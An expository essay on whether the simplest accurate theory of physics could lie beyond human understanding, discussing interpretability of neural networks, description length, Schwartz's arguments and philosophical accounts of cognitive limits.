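# Could the simplest accurate theory of physics be beyond human understanding?

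## The argument that the best theory may be beyond us

Theories in physics are rules for predicting measurements. Newton's law of gravity gives the pull between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. The Standard Model, the current theory of subatomic particles, gives the odds of each outcome when two protons collide. Physicists want theories to be accurate, and among accurate theories they prefer simple ones. They also usually expect that a person with enough training can understand the simplest accurate theory. Some physicists and philosophers think nothing guarantees this, because human brains did not evolve to do physics and the theory might be too hard for anyone to understand.

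Doubts about whether people can find the best theory are older than machine learning. In his lecture *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics, asked why mathematics works so well in physics. He said it was "not at all natural" that laws of nature exist, and even more surprising that people can find them (quoted in the magazine Astronomy, 2019).

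Neural networks have since made the doubt a practical matter. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which are set to useful values by training on data. In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) call programs "oracles" if they predict accurately without relying on a theory that people can follow. Their best-known example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins with superhuman accuracy but contributes nothing directly to the theory of how proteins fold. When an oracle predicts better than every theory people understand, scientists have to decide how much they value understanding.

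### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The accurate description of nature does not depend on human minds.
2. Human comprehension has limits.
3. So the best description of nature, meaning the simplest accurate one, may lie outside those limits.
4. So a demand that scientists use only models they can interpret may cost accuracy.

Premise 1 is hard to deny about nature itself, since the planets orbited the sun long before anyone wrote down a law of gravity. It is less obvious about descriptions of nature, because a description needs a language, and people devised the languages that physicists use.

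The usual support for premise 2 comes from evolution. The astronomer Martin Rees, in *What are the limits of human understanding*, points out that human intuition evolved to cope with everyday life on the African savanna and that brains have changed little since. Rees finds it remarkable that such brains have understood as much as they have, and sees no reason to expect them to understand everything. Some features of reality may be beyond human understanding, just as stars are beyond a monkey's.

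The first two premises show only that premise 3 could be true. A mind with limits may still be able to understand all of physics, just as someone who cannot lift a car may still be able to lift everything in their house. Showing that premise 3 is probably true would take evidence about where the limits of human understanding lie and what the laws of physics are like.

Premise 4 also requires that a machine be able to find and use the description that nobody understands, since otherwise scientists lose nothing by insisting on understanding. There must also be no comprehensible model that does equally well. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) describe how both conditions might hold. AI systems might make discoveries with new kinds of mathematics that they could pass to one another but not explain to people, so that "attempts at human understanding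 might just slow down progress". They offer this as a caveat to their own view that physics cannot do without explicit theory. Physicists can question the parts of a theory and prove them wrong, whereas engineers can only retrain a pure predictor when it fails.

People who accept the possibility therefore disagree about how to respond to it. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) also foresees models that predict extraordinarily well but that no human understands, and regards them as a loss. Scientists use their understanding of a theory to find its errors, form new hypotheses by analogy and connect one field with another, and Jeannot expects all three to suffer.

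The argument must also distinguish a machine from the theory it produces. In an essay for the OECD, Cartwright, of Oxford University, repeats the writer George Dyson's remark that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to behave intelligently. Even if Dyson is right, his remark is about machines, and an unintelligible machine might still produce a law that people can understand. Kaiser and colleagues build on this distinction. Scientists can accept an oracle as it is, try to find out how it works, or ask it for a mathematical theory without knowing how it works. They already judge human theorists' papers without studying the theorists' brains.

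### Models, interpretability and explainability

Talk of "understanding a model" stays vague until someone fixes the terms. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, have done this for particle physics and astronomy. A model, in their sense, is any fixed function f_θ(x) that turns a measurement x into a prediction. The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, which are numbers that earlier measurements have settled. Newton's law fits the pattern:

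F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here x consists of the two masses and the distance r, and the only parameter is G, the strength of gravity. A deep network, which is a neural network with many layers of calculation between input and output, also fits this pattern, but it may have millions of parameters. Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that learned models and physicists' own models differ only in size.

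Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. Newton's law of gravitation is highly interpretable. From the form of the equation alone, a physicist can predict that closed orbits exist whatever the value of G, that doubling G doubles every force, and that the formula breaks down as r approaches zero. A deep network is very hard to interpret, even though anyone with the file can read every parameter and trace every multiplication. Gambhir and colleagues compare this to a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random. A person could work out the next number in principle, but nobody can in practice.

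That comparison is in tension with another in the same review, which likens interpretability to description length, the length of the shortest program that reproduces something. The program for a random number generator can be very short, yet its output is still unpredictable.

Explainability is how far a person can match the parts of a model, once they have interpreted it, to existing scientific knowledge. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for formulas in gravitational data and returns this one for the energy of two bodies:

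V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

A physicist of Newton's time could easily read the formula. The first term is Newton's, but the second would match nothing the physicist knew. The physicist would have to blame the program, distrust the formula or conclude that Newton's theory was incomplete. General relativity later supplied a reason for a term of this form. Any really new theory will start out low in explainability, however simple it is, so low explainability does not show that a theory is beyond human understanding. The argument requires a failure of interpretability that no amount of study would repair.

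In their review, Gambhir and colleagues also describe a technical trade-off related to premise 4. The models that are easiest to interpret tend to be the least expressive, meaning that they can fit the smallest range of functions. For example, a straight-line model is easy to interpret but can fit only straight lines.

### Schwartz's two statements of the argument

Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard University, has made the argument more than once and has not always reached the same conclusion. In *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics*, Schwartz (2021) reviewed the neural networks that had begun to beat physicists' own methods at sorting the debris of particle collisions, and asked whether anyone would learn physics from them. He judged that their successes so far had mostly reproduced interpretations physicists already had.

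One hope was symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that fits data. A program called AI Feynman had used it on noisy data to recover 100 equations that appear in a famous set of physics lectures. Schwartz replied that such programs search combinations of familiar functions, and that a short formula need not be simple. The Dirac equation, which describes particles such as the electron, has five symbols but takes twenty years of education to understand. Even x² is hard for a three-year-old, and perhaps what a network has learned is similarly hard for people of any age.

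Schwartz had no doubt that in some cases physicists would find something they had missed and manage to interpret the networks along traditional lines. But the understanding might also be beyond human intelligence. Quantum field theory takes at least 20 years to learn, and whatever lies beyond quantum mechanics might take 100 years, or 1,000. People would then have to be content that the machine understands, much as someone who knows no economics can benefit from sound economic policy.

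Schwartz thought the most promising outcome was that people would build a new language and new tools for interpreting what the machine produces. The logarithm ln x shows how this might happen. A person can plot it, write it as an infinite series, or treat it as the inverse of eˣ or the integral of 1/x. A logarithmic curve may not seem to deserve a name at first, but people who keep encountering it come to see how general and useful it is.

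The second outcome is less drastic than it sounds, because a subject that takes 1,000 years to learn is not obviously beyond what a human mind can grasp, even though no one lives long enough to learn it. The comparison with economics also leaves out the fact that economists are human.

A year later, *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022), a two-page comment in a physics journal, no longer included the hopeful outcome. Schwartz attributed the wish to understand AI in human terms to "anthropocentric bias" and compared giving it up to accepting that the Earth is not the centre of the Solar System. The argument rests partly on how fast networks grow compared with brains, and partly on how physicists try to interpret networks. They extract a few observables, quantities with a physical meaning such as a mass, and hope that the right combination will match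 the network's performance. Schwartz answered that the network always does better than the observables, that its power lies exactly in this margin, and that the margin will grow.

Schwartz's boldest claim in the comment is that symmetries matter mainly because they help people think. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics the same, such as moving an experiment from one city to another. Physicists prize symmetries, and many would say that a machine that had learned one had understood the physics. But electromagnetic fields behave the same way whether or not anyone knows about relativity. Symmetries let people break a subject into blocks small enough to master. Good notation helps in a similar way, and Schwartz's examples include Einstein's shorthand for sums and Feynman's diagrams of particle processes.

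A machine may not need such aids. It may have concepts more powerful than symmetry that people can never understand, and Schwartz saw no more reason to expect it to explain them than to expect people to teach calculus to a cat. He was replying to the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues, who had proposed that a machine that understands something should be able to teach it to a person.

This is an argument by analogy. The comment reports no experiment in which a network did without a symmetry that people need. It also treats the human habit of breaking things into manageable blocks as a crutch in 2022, whereas a year earlier Schwartz had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same habit, seeing "no limit to our capacity to compartmentalize, simplify, and extrapolate".

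Schwartz has mostly kept to the more pessimistic view. In the lecture slides *10,000 Einsteins*, Schwartz (2024) adds that people can hold only five to nine concepts in working memory and like simple-looking equations, while machines can handle systems that no simple equation governs. The slides also return to the gap in the economics comparison. Schwartz does not understand the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is glad that somebody does, and asks whether that somebody has to be human. A machine that understood the theory of everything could use it and give people a simplified account. Schwartz grants that this is not what physicists want, but "maybe it's the best we will get".

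In a March 2026 talk, Schwartz again suggested that people may be incapable of understanding such a theory, as cats are of understanding chess (Chua 2026, *Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?*). Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind objected from the same stage that asking good questions is the essence of physics and is still up to people. His objection doesn't rebut Schwartz's suggestion, because a person can ask an excellent question and fail to follow the answer. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz has also summed up the 2022 comment more mildly, as a forecast that passing understanding between biological and artificial intelligence would become "a fundamental challenge", which leaves open the possibility that people might meet it.

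### Three complaints in one word

People who call a theory incomprehensible may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

People who say the best theory may be beyond us may mean that the law is too long. Suppose the most compact accurate rule for some phenomenon had a million independent parameters. Each step of the calculation would be plain arithmetic, but nobody could hold all of it in mind. Schwartz's remark about working memory concerns this kind of difficulty, as does the fact that deep networks are hard to interpret.

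People who say the best theory may be beyond us may mean that its consequences are too hard to compute. Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons, is a complete theory, and the proton's mass follows from it in principle. But Schwartz notes that calculating the mass takes very long calculations. Physicists often work with this theory by adding successive corrections, which they count in "loops", and Gambhir and colleagues give a ten-loop prediction as an example of a nearly impossible calculation. Even without the result, a physicist can know some things about it, such as how it varies with the strength of the force.

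Or they may mean that the law is too strange. It fits on one line and people can calculate with it, but nobody can say what the world would have to be like for it to be true. People make this complaint about quantum mechanics more than about any other theory, though Rees thinks human brains have managed to grasp the quantum world.

A shorter formulation would resolve the first complaint and a faster computer would resolve the second, but neither would resolve the third. The complaints are also not equally relevant to premise 4. Physicists can write down, check and use a law without understanding what it means, so requiring models to be interpretable, in Gambhir and colleagues' sense, need not exclude such a law. Some cases are hard to classify. The Dirac equation is very short, but learning what its five symbols stand for takes many of those twenty years, so its difficulty may still be a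 matter of length.

Each premise needs its own test. Premise 1 depends on what "simplest" means and on whether a different descriptive language would make a different theory simplest. Premise 2 needs an account of what it takes to understand a theory, and then an actual theory that people have failed to understand. Premise 3 remains only a possibility unless learned models have found something in physical data that people can neither extract from the models nor learn. Premise 4 depends on how the accuracy of models that people can interpret compares with that of the best models they cannot.

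## What "simplest" means, and why a short description can be hard to follow

The argument compares theories that physicists have written down with theories that perhaps nobody could read. Physicists usually judge a theory's simplicity by looking at it, which wouldn't work for a theory they couldn't read, so the comparison needs a measure that applies to both kinds. The standard measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at independently in the 1960s.

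### Counting simplicity in bits

Take a string of digits x and a computer U that runs programs. The description length of x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and then stop:

K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

If x is a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, a one-line program can print it, so its description length is tiny. If x records a million coin tosses, a program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole record. π has a small description length even though its digits seem to follow no pattern, because a single program can compute any requested digit, as Manin (2013) points out in *Kolmogorov Complexity as a Hidden Factor of Scientific Discourse*.

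Most strings, like the coin tosses, can barely be compressed, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can shrink by more than ten bits. Measurements that a law can compress are therefore unusual. In *Uncomputability and physical law*, Lloyd (2013) describes all of science as a search for increasingly concise descriptions of data.

The subscript U is there because the answer depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run on a computer built for another if someone puts an interpreter, a translating program, in front of it. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so for any two languages U and V

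|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where c depends on the languages but not on x. For a string of a trillion bits, c hardly matters. Laws of physics are much shorter than that. Soklakov (2001), in *Occam's Razor as a formal basis for a physical theory*, tried to derive the equations of mechanics from the principle that the simplest laws prevail, and warned that error terms which are negligible for long strings are too large to ignore for simple laws.

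Description length in this form applies to exact reproduction, whereas physical theories nearly always leave some error. Statisticians therefore use a score with two parts, which *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives as

L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the theory H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D to someone who already has the theory. The second description amounts to a list of corrections to the theory's predictions. An accurate theory needs only small corrections, and halving the typical error saves about one bit per measurement.

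Fitting data by brute force does not improve the score. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, notes that a polynomial with enough terms will pass through any set of points. But its coefficients take about as much space to write down as the points themselves.

### Planets in a table, a law and a network

To see how the score works, suppose an astronomer has n positions of one planet, each recorded as two 15-bit angles. A table of these positions takes 30n bits. It reproduces the data exactly but contains no theory.

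Now suppose that a program for a law of motion takes 2,000 bits and that the planet's orbit needs six constants of 40 bits each, which makes 2,240 bits. The law narrows each position down to about eight possibilities out of a billion, so correcting each prediction takes 3 bits. The total for n positions is 2,240 + 3n bits.

A neural network with 5,000 parameters of 32 bits each takes 160,000 bits to describe, ignoring the short program that runs it. If its typical error is half the law's, its corrections take 2 bits per position, for a total of 160,000 + 2n bits.

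| Number of positions, n | Table (bits) | Law (bits) | Network (bits) | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,500 | 2,390 | 160,100 | Table |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 5,240 | 162,000 | Law |
| 100,000 | 3,000,000 | 302,240 | 360,000 | Law |
| 200,000 | 6,000,000 | 602,240 | 560,000 | Network |

Which model is simplest depends on the number of positions, n. The table is shortest up to 82 positions, and the law becomes shortest at 83. The network takes 157,760 more bits to write down than the law but saves one bit per position, so it becomes shorter than the law once n passes 157,760.

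The crossing point also depends on the precision of the measurements and of the parameters. If the astronomer's instrument had been too crude to reveal either model's errors, neither total would include corrections, and the network's total would always be larger. Storing its parameters in 16 bits rather than 32 would lower the crossing point to 77,760, provided that the network's predictions did not get worse.

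This choice is awkward for real networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the two-part score depends on how finely one rounds the network's parameters, and that it generally overstates how many bits are needed to describe the data. The paper describes an alternative that doesn't require writing down the parameters. Sender and receiver train identical networks on the data sent so far, and the sender transmits only what the network fails to predict. With this method, the network in the example might require far fewer than 160,000 bits.

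A change of programming language might add a few thousand bits to the law or to the network, which would move the crossing point by only a few thousand positions. So when one theory is more accurate than another and data are plentiful, the language hardly matters. But if two theories predict equally well, no amount of data will favor one over the other, and the choice of language can determine which is simpler. This is a problem for premise 1, since nothing in nature determines which language to use.

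Even if the network scored lowest, the simplest model might still be one that people can understand. An elliptical orbit is only an approximation, as Manin notes, because it leaves out the planets' pull on one another. Suppose a physicist adds those pulls, using 2,000 more bits, and the errors shrink to match the network's. The new total, 4,240 + 2n, is below the network's for every n. The network's success would have shown that the old law was missing something, but people could understand what was missing. Premise 3 requires a case in which no such repair exists.

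### The same score on real measurements

Cosmologists have applied the two-part score to one of their own basic laws. The Friedmann equation relates the rate H at which the universe expanded to the redshift z, which measures how far back in time one is looking:

H² = H₀²(Ω_Λ + Ω_m(1 + z)³)

H₀ is today's expansion rate, and the two Ωs stand for the amounts of dark energy and matter. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) describes a program that generated all 5.2 million formulas up to a certain size from a fixed list of operators and scored each one on measurements of the expansion. About 40 scored better than the Friedmann equation.

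Desmond reports that the best formula for 32 measurements from ageing galaxies was H² = θ(1 + z)², where θ is the only adjustable number. By the score, it was about 1,240 times as probable as the Friedmann equation. For 1,590 exploding stars, the best formula was H² = θ(1 + z)^(1+z), and the corresponding factor was 136.

Desmond does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. All three formulas behave almost identically over the range of the data, and when data are scarce, the shorter formula scores better. A test on galaxies supports this reading. When researchers generated artificial data from a known formula, the search did not rank that formula as the simplest accurate description. It ranked formulas that behave differently where gravity is weakest higher.

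The length of a formula also depends on the language it is written in. The formula tan(x) is shorter than sin(x)/cos(x) only if tan is on the list of operators. When Desmond searched for a formula for the energy of the field that may have driven the universe's earliest expansion, the top result was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field. It is short, but Desmond doubts that any sensible particle theory would lead to it.

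So Desmond changed the score to favour formulas that resemble those in a catalogue of published theories, and more plausible formulas then ranked highest. This is reasonable when the data amount to only three numbers, but it makes the definition of "simplest" depend partly on human taste, because people wrote the catalogue. A physicist who uses such a score is more likely to find that the best theory is one people can follow.

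### Nobody can certify the simplest theory

A theory's description length is at most the length of any working program for it, but no general method can show that a given program is the shortest. Lloyd proves this with a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest number that requires more than twelve words to specify". The phrase seems to specify in eleven words a number that requires more than twelve.

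Suppose an ℓ-bit program could compute the description length of any number. A programmer could then extend it to go through the numbers in order and print the first whose description length exceeds ℓ plus a billion bits. The added instructions would take far fewer than a billion bits, so the extended program would itself be a description of that number shorter than ℓ plus a billion bits. But the number was chosen because it has no description that short, so the ℓ-bit program cannot exist.

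A direct search for the shortest theory fails for a related reason. One could run every program in order of length until one reproduces the data, but some programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. However long one waits, a shorter theory than the best one found might be among the programs still running.

Physicists can therefore show that a theory is not the simplest by finding a shorter one, but they have no general way to confirm that a theory is the simplest. Machines have the same limit, because the proof applies to any computer. In practice, the argument has to be about the best theories that people and machines have found, rather than the simplest accurate one.

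If a theory has to deliver its predictions within a fixed time, the search becomes possible, because one can discard any program that overruns. Lloyd shows that the task is then NP-complete, meaning that checking a proposed answer is quick but nobody knows a quick way to find one. He called it "probably exponentially hard". That guess has less support than it had in 2013, when many researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the hypothesis in October 2026.

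The refutation does not give scientists a practical way to search for theories. OpenAI had announced its own refuting algorithm a day earlier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that this algorithm still tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

### Short laws and long initial conditions

A complete description of the world would include where everything is, and no one expects to hold all of that in mind. Manin argues that scientific theories, from ancient astronomy to the Standard Model, divide into a short part, the laws, and a part that may be indefinitely long. The long part consists of initial conditions and other observed facts, such as each planet's position and speed on a certain date. Manin compares the laws to a program and the observations to its input.

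In the invented example, the law took 2,000 of the 2,240 bits and the orbit of one planet took the other 240. Describing a second planet would take only 240 more bits, because physicists could reuse the law. The network's parameters are not separated into a law and an orbit, so its owner may have to train it again for a new planet.

The argument is much more interesting as a claim about laws than as a claim about initial conditions. A claim about initial conditions would be trivially true, since nobody can memorise the positions of all the stars.

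Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, roughly estimated the length of the laws of the Standard Model plus gravity. The main formula and its twenty or so measured constants would fit on one page, definitions of the symbols would take another, and the underlying mathematics would take a third. A program that simulated the universe from these laws, very inefficiently, might take ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. Hutter guessed that the shortest possible program could be a tenth of that length.

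Hutter concedes that the combined theory behind this estimate is probably inconsistent as it stands, and that it does not predict the outcomes of random events. The formula is also less tidy than "one line" suggests. Manin prints it in full, and it is far longer than anything students meet at school. Even so, people can work through ten pages. Even if Hutter's estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred, the known fundamental laws would fit in a large textbook.

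Length alone can be a poor guide, as another of Hutter's examples shows. Writing the counting numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101, and so on) produces an infinite string that contains every finite string, including a complete digital record of the universe. A few lines of code can print it. As a theory of everything, it is short but useless, because nobody can predict anything from it without knowing where in the string to look. Specifying that position would take about as many bits as the record itself.

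Hutter's remedy is to add the number of bits needed to locate the observer. In ordinary cosmology that number is small, since about 75 bits would pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed. The same method applies to the old dispute about the solar system. A model with the Sun at the centre needs extra instructions to convert its predictions into what people see from Earth, so it is the better theory only if it saves more bits elsewhere than those instructions add. Hutter judges that it clearly does.

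### Short laws with costly consequences

The Dirac equation has only five symbols, but it is longer by Hutter's count because a program has to define each one. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism fit on a T-shirt, but Lloyd similarly argues that the more tersely they are written, the harder they are to unpack, and that a fair count should include the code that calculates their predictions.

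Other laws are short even with every definition included, but their consequences are hard to work out. One kind of cellular automaton starts with a row of cells, each black or white. Each new row appears below the last, and the colour of each cell in it depends only on the three nearest cells above. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits specify the whole rule, and a child can apply it. Yet one of these rules, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable first row. There may be no better way to find its millionth row than to work out all the rows before it.

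According to Lloyd, physical systems with this ability are common, and some ordinary questions about them have no computable answer. One is whether a system has an energy gap, a definite step between its lowest energy and the next. Lloyd considers a quantum system that carries out a computation while a clock counts the steps. If the computation stops, the system passes through finitely many states and its energies are separate values. If the computation runs forever, the energies form a continuous range. Determining whether there is a gap would therefore require determining whether the computation ever stops, which no general method can do.

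The central formula of quantum chromodynamics fits on one line, with one term for the gluons that carry the strong force and another for the quarks that feel it. But calculating the proton's mass from it takes a supercomputer. Schwartz noted in 2021 that such calculations were still less accurate than physicists would like, and suggested that machine-learning models might speed them up.

Quantum mechanics in general has this feature. Fifty particles that can each be in one of two states have 2^50 possible arrangements, or about 10^15. A full description of the particles gives each arrangement an amplitude, a number from which physicists calculate its probability. Each additional particle doubles the number of amplitudes needed.

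De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues were the first to simulate a general 50-qubit system (*Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, 2025). Storing the amplitudes at full precision would have taken 16,384 tebibytes of memory, eight times what they could use on the supercomputer. They made the amplitudes fit by storing each one in two bytes instead of sixteen, which generally loses some precision.

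Each step of such a simulation is simple. It multiplies the amplitudes, taken in pairs or fours, by a small table of numbers. De Raedt and colleagues mention that adding numbers on fifty of these particles takes 1,001 steps. A list of those steps could fit on a few pages and exactly describe a final state that might take 10^15 numbers to write out. Physicists can store far fewer numbers when the particles are only weakly entangled, meaning that their states have little to do with one another.

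Lloyd remarks that quantum weirdness seems as hard for ordinary computers to simulate as it is for people to understand. A large quantum computer would remove the difficulty of simulating it, but people would still find it hard to understand.

Some theorists would define simplicity by computing time as well as program length. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber proposes a "speed prior", a measure that favours histories of the universe that a short program could produce quickly. He argues that if the universe follows the speed prior, apparently random events such as radioactive decay must have a hidden pattern, because a short, fast program generates them.

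Hutter, by contrast, calls the quantum theory of electricity and magnetism "computationally a nightmare" but still considers it the theory of all electrical, magnetic and chemical processes.

Hutter's separation is more useful for the question of human understanding, because people can know a law well and still need a machine to work out its consequences. A network that learned to estimate the proton's mass would be opaque, but physicists would lose very little by relying on it, since they already have the underlying theory and can use it to check the network's estimates. Premise 4 describes a more serious loss, in which people cannot understand the law itself.

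### Why the laws might be within reach

The success of physics so far counts against all this. Most readers of Wigner's lecture have focused on its puzzle about mathematics, but Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, focuses on why the physicist's "often crude experience" so frequently leads to an accurate description. Roberts, a theoretical physicist, thinks this happens because the laws are sparse, meaning that they contain far fewer adjustable numbers than the experiments they describe.

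If every group among the fifty particles could interact with its own strength, a theory would need about 2^50 numbers. Measuring them all would take roughly as many experiments as anyone could ever perform on the system, so the finished theory would be a table of results with nothing left to predict.

Now suppose that particles interact only in pairs. There are 1,225 pairs, so 1,225 numbers are enough. If the particles sit in a line and affect only their neighbours, the number falls to 49. If the interaction is also the same everywhere along the line, one number is enough. For N particles, Roberts's count falls from about 2^N to a power of N, then to a multiple of N, and finally to a constant.

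Known physics looks like the end of this sequence. Roberts's example is the electric charge, which enters the theory of light and matter as a number close to 1/137. Once physicists have measured it, they can predict the result of almost any experiment with light and matter, on Earth or the Moon.

This partly explains why Hutter's estimate is ten pages. It is also the best reason in this literature to doubt that the remaining laws are too long for people to understand. If those laws are also sparse and local, they should be short. That is an extrapolation, but it has a good record, since every fundamental law found so far has been simple in form, as Soklakov observes.

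The record may partly reflect selection, since it includes only the laws physicists have been able to find. Manin stresses that they found these laws by restricting themselves to particular scales and kinds of matter. The length of any law they have not found is unknown. Lloyd mentions superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures, which had no agreed theory when he wrote, and warns that finding even one concise theory of such a phenomenon might be an uncomputable problem.

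Roberts describes a different kind of selection effect. People are small, local objects, so the experiments they can perform and think about are local too. An experiment that depended on delicate relations among particles spread across the galaxy would look like noise to them, or would take too long to carry out. Roberts also speculates that observers could not exist without sparse laws. If physics is comprehensible partly because people ask local questions, there could be regularities they never notice. Learned models would mostly miss them too, because they train on data from the same instruments.

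The consequences of a sparse law can also be hard to work out. Fifty particles in a line may obey a law with one adjustable number, but describing their state can still take 10^15 amplitudes. A sparse law doesn't guarantee a short rule for the data physicists collect, either. The laws behind a proton collision are sparse, but a detector at the Large Hadron Collider records the debris as data with around a hundred million dimensions. Physicists train their neural networks on this kind of data, and as Schwartz says, no one can visualise a distribution over that many dimensions.

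## What understanding a theory requires, and whether human minds have a fixed limit

Whether a theory could be beyond human understanding depends on what it takes to understand a theory. Nobody can visualise a hundred million dimensions, but physicists understand plenty of things they cannot visualise.

### Seeing roughly what follows

According to one influential criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they "can recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of the theory without calculating them exactly. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposed the criterion, and Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, later developed it in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. The wording here is as quoted in Khalifa's 2017 review of the book.

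The kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules, passes easily. If someone heats a sealed tin, a physicist can see at once that the molecules will hit the walls harder and the pressure will rise, and needs a calculation only to find out by how much.

Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the scientists as well as on the theory. De Regt surveys nearly three centuries of physics and finds that physicists relied on mechanical models in some periods and on pictures or general principles in others. None of these helped in every case. A theory that baffles one generation can become intelligible to the next because the next has different skills. So a first-year student's inability to see what follows from the Dirac equation is evidence about the student's training but hardly any about human limits.

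Lawler points out in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility* that de Regt's test is only a sufficient condition, so scientists who fail it might still understand the theory in some other way. For example, people can completely understand Rule 110, a cellular automaton simple enough for a child to apply, and still have no idea what its millionth row looks like.

Successful prediction may be too weak a test of understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the ability to predict as only one part of scientific understanding, because people can learn how a thing will behave without being able to put what they know into words. Someone who had worked with a neural network for years might predict its outputs well but be unable to explain to a colleague how they did it, and by that standard they would not understand the network.

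### Having a theory and grasping it

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) distinguishes two abilities that writers on human limits often treat as one. Representational access is the ability to build an accurate theory of some part of the world. Imaginative understanding is an immediate, intuitive grasp of what the theory says. The paper's example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube.

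A mathematician can work out a tesseract's properties from coordinates. Each corner of a square has two coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2² = 4 corners. A cube has 2³ = 8 and a tesseract has 2⁴ = 16. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one coordinate, so four edges meet at every corner of a tesseract. Each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 / 2 = 32 edges. A square face appears when two of the four coordinates vary and the other two stay fixed. There are six ways to choose the pair that varies and four ways to fix the other two, so a tesseract has 6 × 4 = 24 faces.

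Anyone who follows this reasoning has an accurate theory of the tesseract. But Boudry and colleagues doubt that even mathematicians can imagine one the way everybody can imagine a cube.

De Regt's criterion requires more than the first ability but less than the second. A mathematician who cannot picture a tesseract still knows, without counting, that adding a fifth dimension will double the number of corners. Physicists who complain that a theory is too strange usually lack imaginative understanding of it, but they may still meet de Regt's criterion. Quantum mechanics is the obvious test case.

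Schwartz's prediction fits a possibility that Boudry and colleagues think the linguist Noam Chomsky overlooked, in which science goes on producing accurate theories after people can no longer comprehend them. A machine that understood physics on everyone's behalf would bring this about.

It is less clear whether people would then have representational access. Boudry and colleagues count computers among the aids that give people access, and note that no scientist could model the climate unaided. If a trained network counts as the same sort of aid, its owners already have an accurate theory and lack only an understanding of it. But climate scientists wrote the equations in their models and can say what each one is for. Nobody wrote a network's parameters, so its owners have much less access to its theory than climate scientists have to theirs.

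Boudry and colleagues also distinguish hard limits, where progress suddenly stops, from soft limits, where each step takes more effort than the last but no step is impossible. They make a second distinction between the limits of an unaided brain and those of a brain with aids. For example, human eyes cannot see ultraviolet light, but people have long known about it because instruments convert it into something they can see.

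Schwartz's hypothetical theory, which takes 1,000 years to learn, could be within human understanding in principle, but no one lives long enough to learn it. For one person, that is as much of an obstacle as a fixed limit on what human minds can understand. It is less of an obstacle for a community, whose members can pass on unfinished work or find a faster way to learn the theory.

### The case for a fixed limit

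The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the most general argument, which Boudry and colleagues summarise. Any finite mind has some built-in structure that determines what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". The argument applies to every finite mind, including any machine, and does not rely on evolution.

Chomsky (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from biology, arguing that the properties that give the human mind its enormous scope should also limit the questions it can pose and answer. He calls the questions people can address "problems" and those beyond them "mysteries", and the line between the two would be different for another species. In a passage that Murphy (2025) quotes, Chomsky adds that the existence of limits is a truism, and a fortunate one, because a mind without limits would have no internal structure. For instance, the same traits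 that prepare a child to learn any human language may make it hard for the child to learn a language of some other kind.

Even if Fodor and Chomsky are right that some thoughts are beyond us, it doesn't follow that the laws of physics are among them. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, argues that Fodor and Chomsky confuse the ways people can represent the world with the parts of the world they can represent. Alien scientists with very different minds might describe the motion of the planets in a form that no person could follow, but people could still describe the same motion in their own way.

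Vlerick's reply works better against premise 4 than against premise 3. The aliens' description might be shorter than any that people could follow, and then the simplest accurate theory would be beyond human understanding. But if the longer human theory predicted just as well, scientists who insisted on it would lose no accuracy.

Colin McGinn, another philosopher, has a more specific argument. He defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp" of that property (quoted in Boudry and colleagues). In *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), McGinn notes that Fodor had already used the term "epistemic boundedness", and complains that the popular label "mysterian" suggests a fondness for spooky things. He believes that the answers people cannot reach are perfectly natural.

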